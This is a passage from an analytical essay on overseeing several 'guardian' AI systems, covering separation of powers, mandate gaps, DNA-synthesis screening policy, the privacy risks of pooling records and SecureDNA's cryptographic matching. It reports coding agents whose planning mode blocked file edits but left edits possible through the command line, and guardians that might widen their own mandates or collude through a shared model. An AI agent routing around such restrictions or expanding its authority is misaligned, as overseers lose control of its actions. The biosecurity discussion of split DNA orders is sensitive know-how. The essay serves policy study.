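The historical record fits this fairly well. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* cites Watergate, the 1975 inquiry into domestic spying and the Iran-Contra hearings, all under a Democratic Congress and a Republican president. Republican Congresses impeached two Democratic presidents, Andrew Johnson in 1868 and Bill Clinton in 1998. Donald Trump's two impeachments came later and follow the pattern, since the opposing party held the House both times. But a list of famous confrontations is weak evidence by itself, because it leaves out the times when a divided government did nothing. There are also exceptions. In 1966 J. William Fulbright,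 a Democratic senator, held televised hearings critical of a Democratic president's war in Vietnam.

In *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, Elinson (2023) studies disagreements of this kind in the Clinton and Trump impeachments and in major attempts to reform immigration, health care and social security. Elinson concludes that unified and divided government are "fundamentally incomplete heuristics", and argues that how far a president threatens the authority of Congress also depends on how divided the parties are internally.

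Anything that gives separate guardians or their operators a common interest could weaken the division between them, as a political party can between branches of government. Examples include a shared ministry, a shared supplier or perhaps a shared foundation model. The monitor's veto over the responder would then stay in the statute, but nobody would use it. Elinson's point offers some hope, because two agencies under one minister may still disagree, but designers cannot count on them to do so when it is needed.

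Madison also saw size as a safeguard against combinations. He argued that a majority will seldom unite for an unjust purpose in a large republic with many interests and sects, while factions could combine easily in a state as small as Rhode Island. Drexler similarly prefers many different systems to a few similar ones. Three guardians are much more like the small state, so by Madison's reasoning they could combine easily.

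### Emergencies

Much of catastrophe prevention happens in emergencies, when legal limits are under the greatest strain. Pennsylvania's executive, for example, frequently broke the state constitution, and Madison noted in its defence that many of the breaches arose from the necessities of the war or were recommended by Congress or the commander in chief.

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that legislators and judges know less than the executive in a crisis and act more slowly, so legislators delegate broad powers and judges defer. In their view, the remaining restraints on a president are political, including elections, public opinion and the need to seem trustworthy. Pildes replied in a 2012 review that they underrate the law, partly because obeying it is one of the main ways a president can show good faith. Some cases support him.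 In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills, and Truman gave them back.

That ruling came about eight weeks after the seizure, which is quick for a court but too slow to stop an attack that lasts a few minutes. The restraints that each side of the debate relies on would also be weaker for a guardian. Voters can punish only what they hear about, and operators would keep many of the responder's actions secret. A president who breaks the law needs officials to carry out the order, and some may refuse, whereas the responder carries out its own decisions.

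Legal limits could still work afterwards. A statute might let the responder use emergency powers for 48 hours, after which its access credentials would expire unless a court renewed them. The operators would then have to persuade the court to let them continue, rather than being free to continue until somebody stopped them.

### Three branches in software

Expiring credentials are a barrier that Madison did not have. The Virginia legislature could always pass an act that it had no authority to pass, but a program without the required key cannot disconnect a computer, whatever its operators want. Several designs from 2026 try to use this difference to create a separation of powers for AI agents.

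In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) uses "logic monopoly" to mean that an agent plans, carries out and evaluates its own work. Ruan would divide these jobs among three branches. The legislative branch writes the limits of each task into smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly. The executive branch works inside secure hardware that can prove which code it is running. The judicial branch checks the output before anyone can use it, and can refer problems to a tribunal organised through blockchain rules. Ruan illustrates this with a design-level case study of payments between countries.

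*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes a separation of powers for agents that belong to many owners. The agents propose and vote on rules for each task, software carries the rules out, and people judge the results. Access controls in the smart contracts prevent one branch from using another's functions. Every agent is tied to a human owner, who loses a deposit if the agent misbehaves. The human panel can freeze operations, order sanctions and amend the constitution, which the agents cannot alter.

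The panel can therefore both judge cases and rewrite the highest law. This may be acceptable by Madison's test, since the agents keep the power to make ordinary rules, and most people would want humans to have the last word. But the human branch then has to be trustworthy, and its safeguards are mostly financial. On a panel of seven, each adjudicator deposits a seventh of the mission's value. Corrupting the panel takes five adjudicators, who would together risk about 71% of that value. Ruan and Zhang conclude that bribery would be economically irrational. That holds only if the briber expects to gain less than the bribes cost, and somebody who wants to release a pathogen may not be looking for a profit.

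Four "clerk" agents register participants, run debates, brief voters on the evidence and turn decisions into code. They cannot vote, and contracts restrict what they do, but the threat analysis assumes they are honest. An agent that prepares the evidence before every vote has some of the influence of the duty officer who chooses which alerts reach the responder. The design also needs at least one honest branch. If most of the agents are hostile and the human panel has been compromised, the software will enforce the hostile agents' rules as reliably as any others.

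The planned tests consist of 40 runs of 200 agents over 200 rounds. Halfway through, the experimenters would add 15 hostile agents, five of them voting as a bloc, and remove 20 of the most reputable agents. When *AgentCity* appeared, these tests were still in progress, and only a pilot with five agents and mock contracts was complete. The full experiment replaces the human panel with fixed decision rules, so it cannot show whether people would use their powers to resist, though it may show whether the software keeps the branches apart.

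A third design comes from Goujon (2026), an architect at IBM France. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* has one layer of a company's computer system propose an action, another decide on it, and a third issue the permission. A checkpoint verifies the permission before anything happens. Goujon states that the design assumes a correct checkpoint on every route, intact keys, and that the action carried out is identical to the one the checkpoint verified. The layer that decides can still widen the range of permitted actions by itself. In a guardian, mandate expansion would happen in that layer, and every action under the wider mandate would carry a valid permission.

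| Design | Who sets the rules | Who acts | Who judges | What enforces the boundary | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan | Legislative branch | Agents in secure hardware | Separate verifiers, then a tribunal | Smart contracts and hardware | Design-level case study |
| Ruan and Zhang | Agents, under a constitution that people control | Software | Human panel | Access controls in smart contracts | Five-agent pilot |
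| Goujon | Deciding layer, under human governance | Target layer, after another layer's proposal | Deciding layer | Signed permissions and checkpoints | No empirical results |

Measurements of existing products suggest that software boundaries can also exist only on paper. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, studied 13 configurations of three coding agents and worked out which participants could bring about each outcome, alone or together. The stated roles often differed from the real distribution of power. For example, one product's planning mode restricted the agent's ordinary file editing but left it able to change the same files through the command line. Chen and colleagues also found that adding an agent may only give one more agent the same power, without requiring any two to agree. The same analysis would work for guardians. For each serious action, designers would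 find the smallest group that can carry it out. If the responder can disconnect a data centre alone, the monitor cannot prevent it from doing so, however separate the two systems are.

### What survived in America

The American branches have survived, but the government has grown. Congress set up three executive departments in 1789, and there are now more than a dozen. Much of that growth came from laws that Congress passed and presidents signed, often because both wanted the new programmes. The precedent is therefore better evidence that separate institutions can survive without one absorbing the others than that each will stay within its original mandate.

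Even the first of these is hard to transfer to guardians. The agencies would need independent appointments and budgets, and at least some actions, such as disconnecting a data centre, would have to require more than one agency. These arrangements would not stop an expansion of authority that suited every agency. Preventing that requires an outside check, such as a legislature that must renew each mandate every two years, or a court where a laboratory can challenge the screener's decision to hold its order.

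## What happens when a threat crosses the boundaries between mandates?

A legislature could renew each guardian's mandate every two years without asking whether the mandates together cover the threats. Suppose a group planning an epidemic rents computing power to adapt a biological AI model, buys some synthetic DNA, and probes the computers of a public health agency. The compute monitor finds a training run well below the legal limit, the biosecurity screener finds no match with a known dangerous sequence, and the threat responder finds the sort of probing that large networks receive every day. All three apply their rules correctly and do nothing, although anyone who knew about all three events would want to know more.

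### Gaps, overlaps and spread threats

A gap is a threat that falls under nobody's mandate. The US policy on DNA screening from November 2026 leaves several gaps besides its exemption for privately funded buyers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it applies only in the United States, that it covers new benchtop synthesisers but not the many already in use, and that people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays these comments from the journal *Science*. Closing a gap requires either expanding an existing mandate or adding a new guardian.

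In an overlap, two guardians are responsible for the same threat. A company that trains a pathogen-designing model on a large computing cluster might concern both the monitor and the screener. Overlap can improve detection: if each guardian detects 80% of such cases and their misses are independent, together they detect 96%. But if each set of operators relaxes because the other is watching, and detection falls to 50% each, the pair detects only 75%, less than one attentive guardian would alone. The operators may also interfere with each other, for example if one group wants to collect evidence by letting a suspicious project continue and the other wants to shut it down.

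A spread threat, such as the epidemic plot, has parts that fall under several mandates, but no single mandate covers the whole threat. The three narrow guardians already monitor every part but have no information about how the parts are connected, so adding a fourth would not help much.

The distinction matters because the same failure can lead to very different reforms. After a missed attack, a minister who blames a gap will ask for new powers, while one who blames an overlap will probably ask for a merger. If the threat was spread across several mandates, one guardian might have prevented the attack just by asking another a question.

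### What three weak signals are worth

Bayes' rule shows how much the guardians lose by keeping their signals to themselves. It says how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. Written with odds, the rule is:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely an attacker is to produce the signal than an innocent actor is. Suppose one actor in a million is planning an attack, and each guardian's alarm goes off for 80% of attackers and 4% of innocent actors. Each alarm's ratio is then 0.80/0.04, or 20.

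One alarm raises the probability of an attack from 0.0001% to about 0.002%, so an investigator who followed up such alarms would expect to question about 50,000 people for each attacker found. If all three alarms go off and are independent, the odds rise by a factor of 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000, and the probability is about 0.8%. If an investigation is worthwhile only above 0.5%, a guardian that knows only about its own alarm is right to ignore it, even when the three alarms together would justify an investigation.

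The table applies the same figures to 10 million actors, 10 of whom are attackers.

| When investigators act | Attackers found | Innocent actors flagged | Chance that a flagged actor is an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular guardian raises an alarm | 8 | 400,000 | 0.002% |
| Any of the three raises an alarm | 9.9 | 1,150,000 | 0.0009% |
| At least two raise an alarm | 9 | 47,000 | 0.02% |
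| All three raise an alarm | 5 | 640 | 0.8% |

Requiring all three alarms cuts an unmanageable caseload to one a small office could handle, but it misses about half the attackers. Requiring two alarms finds nine of the ten attackers, and it both catches more attackers and flags far fewer innocent people than a single guardian does.

To get these results, somebody has to compare the guardians' lists, which together contain about 1.15 million innocent actors. An office that receives all three lists in full learns something about each of those people in order to find the 640 it will investigate. It also has to work out which cloud computing account, DNA customer and internet address belong to the same person. If it links each of the other two records to the first correctly 90% of the time, the number of attackers found falls from five to about four. The office also gains the power to identify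 people across all three systems, which none of the guardians had.

The multiplication assumes that, among both attackers and innocent actors, an alarm from one guardian does not make another alarm more likely. This will often be false for innocent actors. A vaccine company may use a lot of computing power, order pathogen DNA and employ people to test network security. Suppose 4% of innocent actors set off the first alarm, 30% of those set off the second, and half of those set off the third. There would then be 60,000 false triple alarms instead of 640, and the chance that a triple alarm meant an attack would be below 0.01%. Combining signals is worth much less if all three guardians are mainly detecting large biology laboratories.

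### Thirty-six shipments

The best-documented real example comes from the DNA industry. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested companies' order screening in October 2023, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC). Of 38 providers, 36 shipped fragments that together would have been enough to generate the 1918 influenza virus. The companies had no way to know that others were supplying the rest. In *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, Kevin Esvelt, whose laboratory ran the test, called it "surprisingly easy" to obtain the material, even from companies that check their orders.

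The companies all did the same job, so the boundaries here were between operators and their records. Each company read only its own orders, whereas redundant screeners of the kind Drexler's argument supports would each read every order. The companies also had a commercial reason to keep their records apart, because customers' sequences were confidential. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes an early screening program called Blackwatch, which compared orders with a local database so that companies did not have to send those sequences elsewhere.

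This case is harder in one respect than the Bayesian example, where each guardian had at least a weak alarm to contribute. A company that considers a fragment harmless has no alarm to pass on, so anyone looking for the combination would have to compare orders that companies had already approved.

It is easy to read too much into the number of shipments. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group whose members screen an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis, notes in its protocol that no law requires companies to screen sequences, though some sequences are regulated. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Esvelt (2024) accepted that companies do not want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorised buyers and that nobody tells them which researchers and projects are legitimate. Esvelt added that anyone could legally buy enough DNA to make the 1918 virus "as long as that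 DNA is in pieces".

Having the DNA is also far from having a virus. In an earlier test, in 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* had a tiny fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London house. Epstein and colleagues recount that some biosecurity specialists said buying short pieces was only the first step in a complicated process, and that there were many other ways to obtain a pathogen. The MIT buyers were also researchers, so their success does not show how often a real attacker would get past a company's customer checks.

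These are good reasons not to treat 36 out of 38 as the chance of an epidemic, but they don't affect the narrower finding that a company could follow its own procedures and still supply part of something it would have refused to supply whole. The remedy is less clear from the test. Some companies might have recognised their fragment with better screening software, which would need no information from competitors. A shared record is necessary only for fragments that good screening would still classify as harmless.

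### What the American rules now cover

US officials have known about the problem of combined orders since at least 2023, when the government's voluntary guidance recommended that companies consider whether several short orders could add up to a dangerous sequence. A 2024 framework would have made screening a condition of federal research funding and, from 2026, required methods for detecting such combinations. It relied on suppliers to declare that they complied. In May 2025 an executive order required agencies to revise or replace the framework, and the November 2026 policy did so, 15 months after the order's deadline.

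Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the screening standards and tests the screeners. The Department of Health and Human Services, working with the Department of Agriculture, keeps a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. All flagged orders go to federal authorities, as do any concerns that suppliers cannot resolve. Investigators can therefore compare suspicious orders from different companies, but not orders that nobody flagged.

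A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and NTI notes that one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. But a later administration can revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University, quoted by 王, welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but was unsure whether the money would arrive.

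Congress has not yet passed a broader law. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* on 29 January 2026. It would cover anyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, whoever pays for the research. Providers would need to be able to submit information about potentially dangerous orders, in a form that protects privacy, to a mechanism that looks for orders split between companies. The Commerce Department or an independent organisation would run this mechanism.

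In mid-November the bill and its counterpart in the House of Representatives were still pending, and NTI wanted Congress to combine them and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter in favour of legislation, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and by leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The signatories ask for compulsory records as well as screening, partly because records matter when no single sequence would cause concern.

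The U.S. Senate bill on DNA screening also addresses overlaps between agencies, describing authority over biosecurity as "spread among multiple agencies, contributing to slow policymaking". The White House science office would have 90 days to list gaps and redundancies, and would have to consider which powers to combine in one body, possibly a new one. Within 90 days of finishing its plan, the office would have to start carrying it out by administrative action within existing law. The deadline for reporting to Congress is also 90 days, so agencies could start to consolidate their powers before legislators had studied the report.

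### Four remedies and the authority they add

The most direct remedy is to widen the mandates. The screener could read the compute register, and the monitor could read DNA orders from anyone running a large training job. Each might then recognise the epidemic plot on its own. But this gives every guardian involved more authority, and it puts the same threat under more than one mandate, which raises the usual doubts about who should act.

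Wider rules also tend to cover harmless things. A US law of 2004 made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, and defined the virus to include anything with more than 85% of its gene sequence. Epstein and colleagues note that this definition arguably covered the virus used in smallpox vaccine, and manufacturers worried that an ordinary order could involve them in a serious felony. A rule can also have effects outside the country that made it. Hopkins expects that foreign companies may adopt American screening, even without a treaty requiring it, because they want to sell to American customers.

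A coordination layer leaves the three mandates as they are and gives another party the job of comparing records across them. The Harvard biologist George Church proposed one for DNA orders in 2004. His "clearinghouse" would investigate matches with dangerous pathogens, look for related orders from other companies, and contact the police. It would have had more information than any one company. The mechanism in the Senate bill is narrower, since its stated purpose is to detect split orders and it would receive information only about potentially dangerous sequences. Both add authority, even if the guardians' own mandates change little. How much they add depends on what the layer can read, how long it keeps records and whether it can order anyone to act. Some cryptographic methods would let it compare certain records without pooling them.

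Referral rules, which set in advance what one guardian must tell another and when, are more limited. In the numerical example, the screener could send its 400,000 flagged names to the monitor, which would forward only the 16,000 that it had also flagged. The responder would then find the 640 that all three had flagged. This method finds the same five attackers as the office that received every list, but it never shares the names of about 750,000 innocent people on the other two lists. The recipients still gain some authority, because they learn things they could not have looked up themselves. Their operators could also expand that authority later by lowering the threshold for a referral, which is much less conspicuous than asking a legislature for a new mandate.

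A referral rule works only for combinations that somebody has thought of, and only if people follow it. In 2006 seven DNA companies formed a consortium and worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. Companies still find it hard to report a customer to the police, because their business depends on customers trusting them with confidential research. Government agencies also have reasons to withhold information, as the failures before the 11 September 2001 attacks showed.

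The remaining option is to accept some misses. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* argues that screening can meaningfully reduce risk once about 80% of commercial providers do it, as long as attackers cannot tell which providers don't. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a 2030 target of more than 80%, along with a requirement that 90% of providers identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, is less comfortable with partial coverage, arguing that everyone's security depends on the least regulated country. The disagreement is largely about whether attackers can find the providers that don't screen. A public list of approved suppliers helps them somewhat, although unlisted companies may also screen their orders.

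How many misses are tolerable depends on how much harm an attacker can do. In the example, requiring all three alarms leaves about five attackers undetected. If each has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5%. Requiring only two alarms leaves one attacker undetected and reduces the chance to about 1%, but investigators would have to look into roughly 46,000 more innocent people. Nobody would consider investigating that many people to stop credit card fraud, but many governments would to stop a pandemic, and they would then need a coordination layer large enough to handle the investigations.

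Of the four options, only accepting misses gives no guardian more to watch or decide. A government can make misses less dangerous by funding preparations for them. Gronvall, who supports DNA screening, called it only one tool among many and wanted more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness. Those would also help in a natural epidemic, which no screener could prevent.

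## What do separate monitoring systems reveal when their data are pooled?

An office that compares the guardians' records can catch a plot that each guardian would miss, but it can just as easily uncover the private activities of people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose the compute monitor records an account in Leeds renting processors every weekend, the biosecurity screener records somebody in Leeds ordering DNA linked to a rare inherited disease, and the threat responder records one hospital computer connecting to both suppliers. Each record is unremarkable by itself, but together they may point to a particular doctor who is working on a treatment in private, perhaps because a relative has the disease.

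This is the mosaic effect, in which harmless separate records reveal something sensitive once somebody combines them.

### Thirty-three bits

A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer that halves the number of candidates. A fact that is true of one person in *n* carries log₂ *n* bits, so singling out one of the world's 8.2 billion people takes log₂ 8,200,000,000, or about 33 bits. If the monitor holds 12 bits about somebody, the screener 11 and the responder 10, and these facts are independent, pooling them gives 33 bits, about enough to identify that person.

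| Records available | Bits | People who fit, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 12 | 2 million |
| Screener | 11 | 4 million |
| Responder | 10 | 8 million |
| Monitor and screener | 23 | 980 |
| Monitor and responder | 22 | 2,000 |
| Screener and responder | 21 | 3,900 |
| All three | 33 | 1 |

An inspector who checked each guardian separately would correctly conclude that none of them could identify anybody. Real records overlap, which makes identification a little harder even when the data are pooled. If 5 of the 33 bits repeat information another guardian already holds, about 30 people still fit. But the guardians' customers are a much smaller group than humanity, so fewer bits are needed. Among 10 million customers, 23 bits narrow the matches to about one person, so two guardians might identify someone without the third.

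Naming someone who has been singled out still requires a record that contains their name, or a list of names to match the records against. This would be easy in the three-guardian world, because DNA suppliers have to check who their customers are.

*Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013), the best-known measurement of the effect, analyzed 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people, with each person's location recorded by the hour and the nearest antenna. Four randomly chosen points were enough to single out 95% of the people, and two were enough for more than half. Finding one person among 1.5 million takes about 20.5 bits of information, or roughly five from each of the four points. Blurring the data gave little protection against this. The share of unique traces fell with roughly the tenth root of the resolution, so data ten times coarser would still leave about four-fifths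 as many unique traces.

Unlike phone records, much of what guardians would hold is unstructured text, such as a researcher's explanation of an order or an engineer's notes on an incident. Language models can now match this kind of material too. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen and colleagues had models extract identifying details from people's posts, search for similar profiles elsewhere, and then reason about the most promising candidates. One test matched users of the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles, and others matched separate parts of people's Reddit histories. In the best case, the method found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none. The Hacker News users in the test had publicly linked their own accounts, so they may have been easier to find than people who try to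 hide. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li used ordinary models with web search to study 24 interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published without names, and connected six of the interviews to particular scientific works.

### An argument for secrecy becomes an argument for privacy

American law has used the mosaic effect for two nearly opposite purposes. The older one is to keep government documents secret. Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies sometimes refuse to release a harmless-looking record because a foreign intelligence service might combine it with others. David Pozen traced the history of this argument in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005) and found that agencies pressed it harder after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Pozen thought the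 theory "essentially valid", but complained that agencies applied it in ways nobody could disprove, and wanted judges to examine their claims more closely. Jaffer (2010) similarly wrote in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a fact about the world, but that people usually offer it as an argument.

A guardian's operators could make the same argument. If they were asked how often the screener wrongly holds an order, they could reply that an attacker might combine the figure with others to work out the screener's threshold. That might be true, and a court would find the claim very hard to check.

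The second purpose is to limit surveillance. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the police generally need a judge's warrant to conduct one. In 2005 investigators fixed a GPS tracker to a car used by Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner they suspected of dealing cocaine. They had obtained a warrant, but they installed the tracker a day after the warrant expired and outside the jurisdiction it covered. Over 28 days the tracker produced more than 2,000 pages of location data. Anyone could have seen the car on any one of those journeys, and a court had already ruled that following a car on public roads was not a search.

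The federal appeals court in Washington decided in 2010 that tracking a driver's movements for a month was a search, even if tracking any single journey was not. The judges wrote that one visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but that the same visit reveals more when she goes to a baby shop a few weeks later. They took this idea from the government's own secrecy cases. emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* quotes the source passage, which explains that a trivial detail "may appear of great moment to one who has a broad view". Judge David Sentelle disagreed, arguing in a passage that Lawfare reproduces that a driver's reasonable expectation of privacy on the highway is zero, and that adding zeros still gives zero.

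That is arithmetically correct, but it rests on the assumption that a record's privacy doesn't depend on other records. The three guardians' files in the table above identify someone only when they are combined.

When the case reached the Supreme Court in 2012 as *United States v. Jones*, the majority avoided the issue by ruling that attaching the tracker was a trespass. But five justices signed separate opinions that supported some version of the mosaic theory. In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), law professor Orin Kerr argued that courts should reject the theory anyway. He accepted the worry behind it but thought judges could never apply it consistently, because they had always examined an investigation one step at a time. Two of the difficulties he raised are directly relevant to guardians.

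One legal question is whether to count the monitoring of separate agencies together. Suppose tracking a car for seven days counts as a search. If state investigators track a car for five days and federal investigators then track it for another five, whether a search has occurred depends on whether a court adds up the work of two agencies that may not know about each other's tracking. Three guardian AIs could likewise each stay below a legal limit that their combined monitoring exceeds.

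The other difficulty is timing. Fourth Amendment law has mostly governed how the government acquires information, rather than what officials do with it afterwards. If each guardian obtained its records lawfully, combining them might need no further permission. Kerr asks whether a mosaic exists when the government has collected the pieces but never combined them, or combined them but never analysed the result. The concurring justices in *Jones* did not answer this question.

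### What the courts protect now

Kerr's alternative was to treat certain steps as searches however little they reveal. The Supreme Court has since moved toward that approach for phone location data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that obtaining seven days of phone-mast records was a search, but left shorter periods undecided. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), it held that obtaining two hours of Google's location data was also a search. Police looking for a bank robber in Virginia had obtained a warrant for data on every phone within 150 metres of the bank around the time of the robbery.

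In *Chatrie*, the government wanted a grace period before the constitution applied. Justice Elena Kagan replied in the majority opinion that, among other things, nobody would know how to count it. She asked whether federal and state officers who were both investigating would get twelve hours if the limit were six. This is Kerr's puzzle about two agencies, and the Court avoided it by not setting a time limit. Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggests that the ruling may be the practical end of the mosaic theory. Many lower courts had already begun to ask what kind of data the police obtained instead of how much, according to *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, a survey of decisions after *Carpenter*. Kerr called *Chatrie* surprising and expansive in a comment for Stanford Law School.

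A rule that protects particular kinds of data is better protection against phone tracking than a mosaic test, but it may be worse protection against the guardians, because it does not cover a mosaic made entirely from other kinds of data. The three guardians would mostly hold business records (processor rentals, DNA orders and network logs), and American courts have long held that people give up their constitutional privacy in records they hand to a bank or a telephone company. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* notes that the Supreme Court has not fully explained why phone locations are different, and that *Chatrie* leaves open whether agencies may buy revealing data from brokers.

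The warrant in the case let the police choose, in stages and with almost no criteria, which phones to follow beyond the area around the bank and which owners to identify. They first asked for everything on all 19 phones in the area. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out in a separate opinion that they cut the list to nine only because Google insisted, which nothing in the warrant required it to do. In July 2025 Google moved the location records from its own servers to users' phones, so its servers no longer hold a single copy of everybody's movements for an official to search. Google says it can no longer answer such warrants.

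### Questions that no guardian was authorised to ask

Pooling data expands the guardians' mandate, but an audit of their objectives would not detect the change because their training and instructions remain the same. The combined records can reveal things that none of the three guardians could find alone, such as which companies are about to announce a new vaccine, which university laboratories have quietly changed direction, or which chip engineer has been in contact with a journalist.

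The number of possible combinations grows quickly as sets of records are added. Three sets can be used alone or together in seven ways, four of which involve a join. Ten sets can be used in 1,023 ways, of which 1,013 involve a join. A legislature that reviews each guardian separately would examine only the ten that use a single set.

Promising that officials will look at only a small part of the pool doesn't help much. The government made a similar argument in *Chatrie*, and the Supreme Court answered that a two-hour limit means little when officials can pick the two hours from a database of everything.

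The United States has recently moved toward pooling government data. On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "eliminating information silos". The order required agency heads to give designated federal officials full access to unclassified records, remove internal rules that hindered sharing, and seek data from state programmes that receive federal money, including data held by contractors. Its stated purpose was to find waste and fraud, which are real problems and harder to solve when databases are separate.

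In May the Department of Agriculture, citing the order, asked the states for personal details of people who receive food aid. More than 20 states sued, and in October a federal judge in California temporarily barred the department from withholding money from those that refused. In April the tax authorities had agreed to give immigration officials taxpayers' addresses, relying on an older exception in tax law for criminal investigations. Immigration officials asked for 1.28 million addresses and in August received about 47,000. A federal judge in Washington found in November 2025 that the transfer was probably unlawful and suspended the arrangement.

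Something similar to the tax case could happen to a guardian. The tax service's job had not changed, and it had collected the addresses for an ordinary reason, but another agency had a use for them. A statute on the confidentiality of tax returns slowed the transfer because it gave the judge something to enforce. Records of DNA orders and processor rentals would need their own statute.

### Matching records without revealing them

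Separate monitoring systems may not need to pool their data, because cryptography lets two parties find out whether their records match without showing each other the records. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) describes SecureDNA, a working example from the DNA industry that a Swiss foundation offers for free. Kevin Esvelt, whose laboratory ran the test with fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, is one of its designers.

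The customer's order may be a trade secret, and the list of dangerous sequences would help an attacker, so neither side wants to show its data to the other. The obvious trick is to scramble both with a hash, a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, and compare the results. This fails because the pieces of DNA are short: either side could hash every plausible piece and look up the answers. Adding a secret key to the hash fails too if both sides know the key. SecureDNA therefore gives the key to a third party, the keyserver, which never sees what it is scrambling. In simplified form, screening works like this:

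1. Scientists and regulators choose the controlled sequences. Software cuts them into overlapping windows, 30 or 42 letters long for DNA, adds altered versions that would probably still work, and deletes any window that also occurs in harmless sequences.
2. The DNA company's software cuts the customer's order into windows in the same way and turns each one into a mathematical object *M*.
3. The software picks a random secret number *r* and sends *M*ʳ to the keyserver, which cannot recover *M* from it.
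4. The keyserver raises this to the power of its own secret key *k* and returns *M*ʳᵏ.
5. The company's software removes *r*, which leaves *M*ᵏ. It still does not know *k*.
6. It sends *M*ᵏ to a database that holds the controlled windows in the same scrambled form. Equal results mean equal windows. The database answers "accepted", "alert" or "denied", with a signed and dated record of which version of the list it used.

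Anybody who stole *k* could test guesses at leisure, so the designers split it into shares held by five keyservers. Any three servers can do the calculation together, but two servers' shares reveal nothing about *k*. The servers refresh their shares regularly, so a thief would have to break into three of them between refreshes. They also limit how fast a company can send queries, which stops it from reconstructing the list by trial and error.

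Baum and colleagues ran the system on more than 150,000 real orders, totaling 67 million letters, from companies in the United States, Europe and China. It recommended refusing 0.27% of them. Thirty of these recommendations were false alarms, or one for every 5,000 orders, and all involved relatives or mutants of known viruses that were missing from the public gene database. The system missed none of the controlled sequences in the test.

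When nothing in an order matches, screening reveals to the database only the order's length and perhaps that some of its windows also appeared in another customer's order. It reveals nothing to the keyservers. A match reveals to the database which controlled windows were involved. To detect someone collecting a virus in pieces from several suppliers, the database also logs these controlled windows and the company each came from. It does not record the customer.

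Because of that last protection, two universities that each order part of the 1918 virus for legitimate research could leave much the same trace in the log as one attacker using two suppliers. Somebody has to ask the companies for names to tell the two cases apart. The log works only if most suppliers take part.

The three guardians could in principle use the same method on people. In the earlier example with 10 million actors, it could reveal the 640 innocent people on all three lists of suspects and conceal the other 1.15 million or so, which is better than either a pooled database or a chain of referrals. But the method finds exact matches. DNA is always written in the same four letters, while the monitor may identify a person by a cloud account and the responder by an internet address. The guardians would first need a common identifier for everybody, which would also make ordinary pooling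 easy.

### Who writes the list

Private matching protects whatever is not on the list, but it does not protect against the person who decides what goes on it. SecureDNA can screen for any set of sequences its users define. In an earlier version of the paper, Baum and colleagues (2024) explained that by design nobody would know the whole list in readable form. A scientist could add a newly discovered threat without the operators or the other contributors seeing it. The 2026 version suggests that nations might one day screen for threats they have not publicly acknowledged.

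The list is kept secret for good reason, since publishing it would tell attackers which viruses are the most dangerous. But secrecy also makes the list very hard to audit. The signed record proves which version of the list a company used, but not that every entry belongs there. If an official added a rival country's crop gene, the cryptography would hide that entry just as it hides smallpox.

The threshold for refusing an order is also a human choice. In the test, 0.46% of orders matched viruses that can infect people but that no rule controls, and SecureDNA flagged these orders without recommending refusal. If the operators decided to refuse them too, refusals would nearly triple, from 0.27% to 0.73% of orders, with no change to the cryptography. The effect is larger when several guardians match their lists. If each doubled the share of innocent people it flags from 4% to 8%, the number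 on all three lists would rise eightfold, from 640 to 5,120. The system would reveal all the new names while still being private in the technical sense.

Repeated questions are another weakness. Each yes-or-no answer can reveal up to one bit of information, and 33 well-chosen answers are enough to identify anyone on earth. A matching service for guardians would therefore need to limit both the number and the content of questions, and someone other than the asker would have to enforce those limits.

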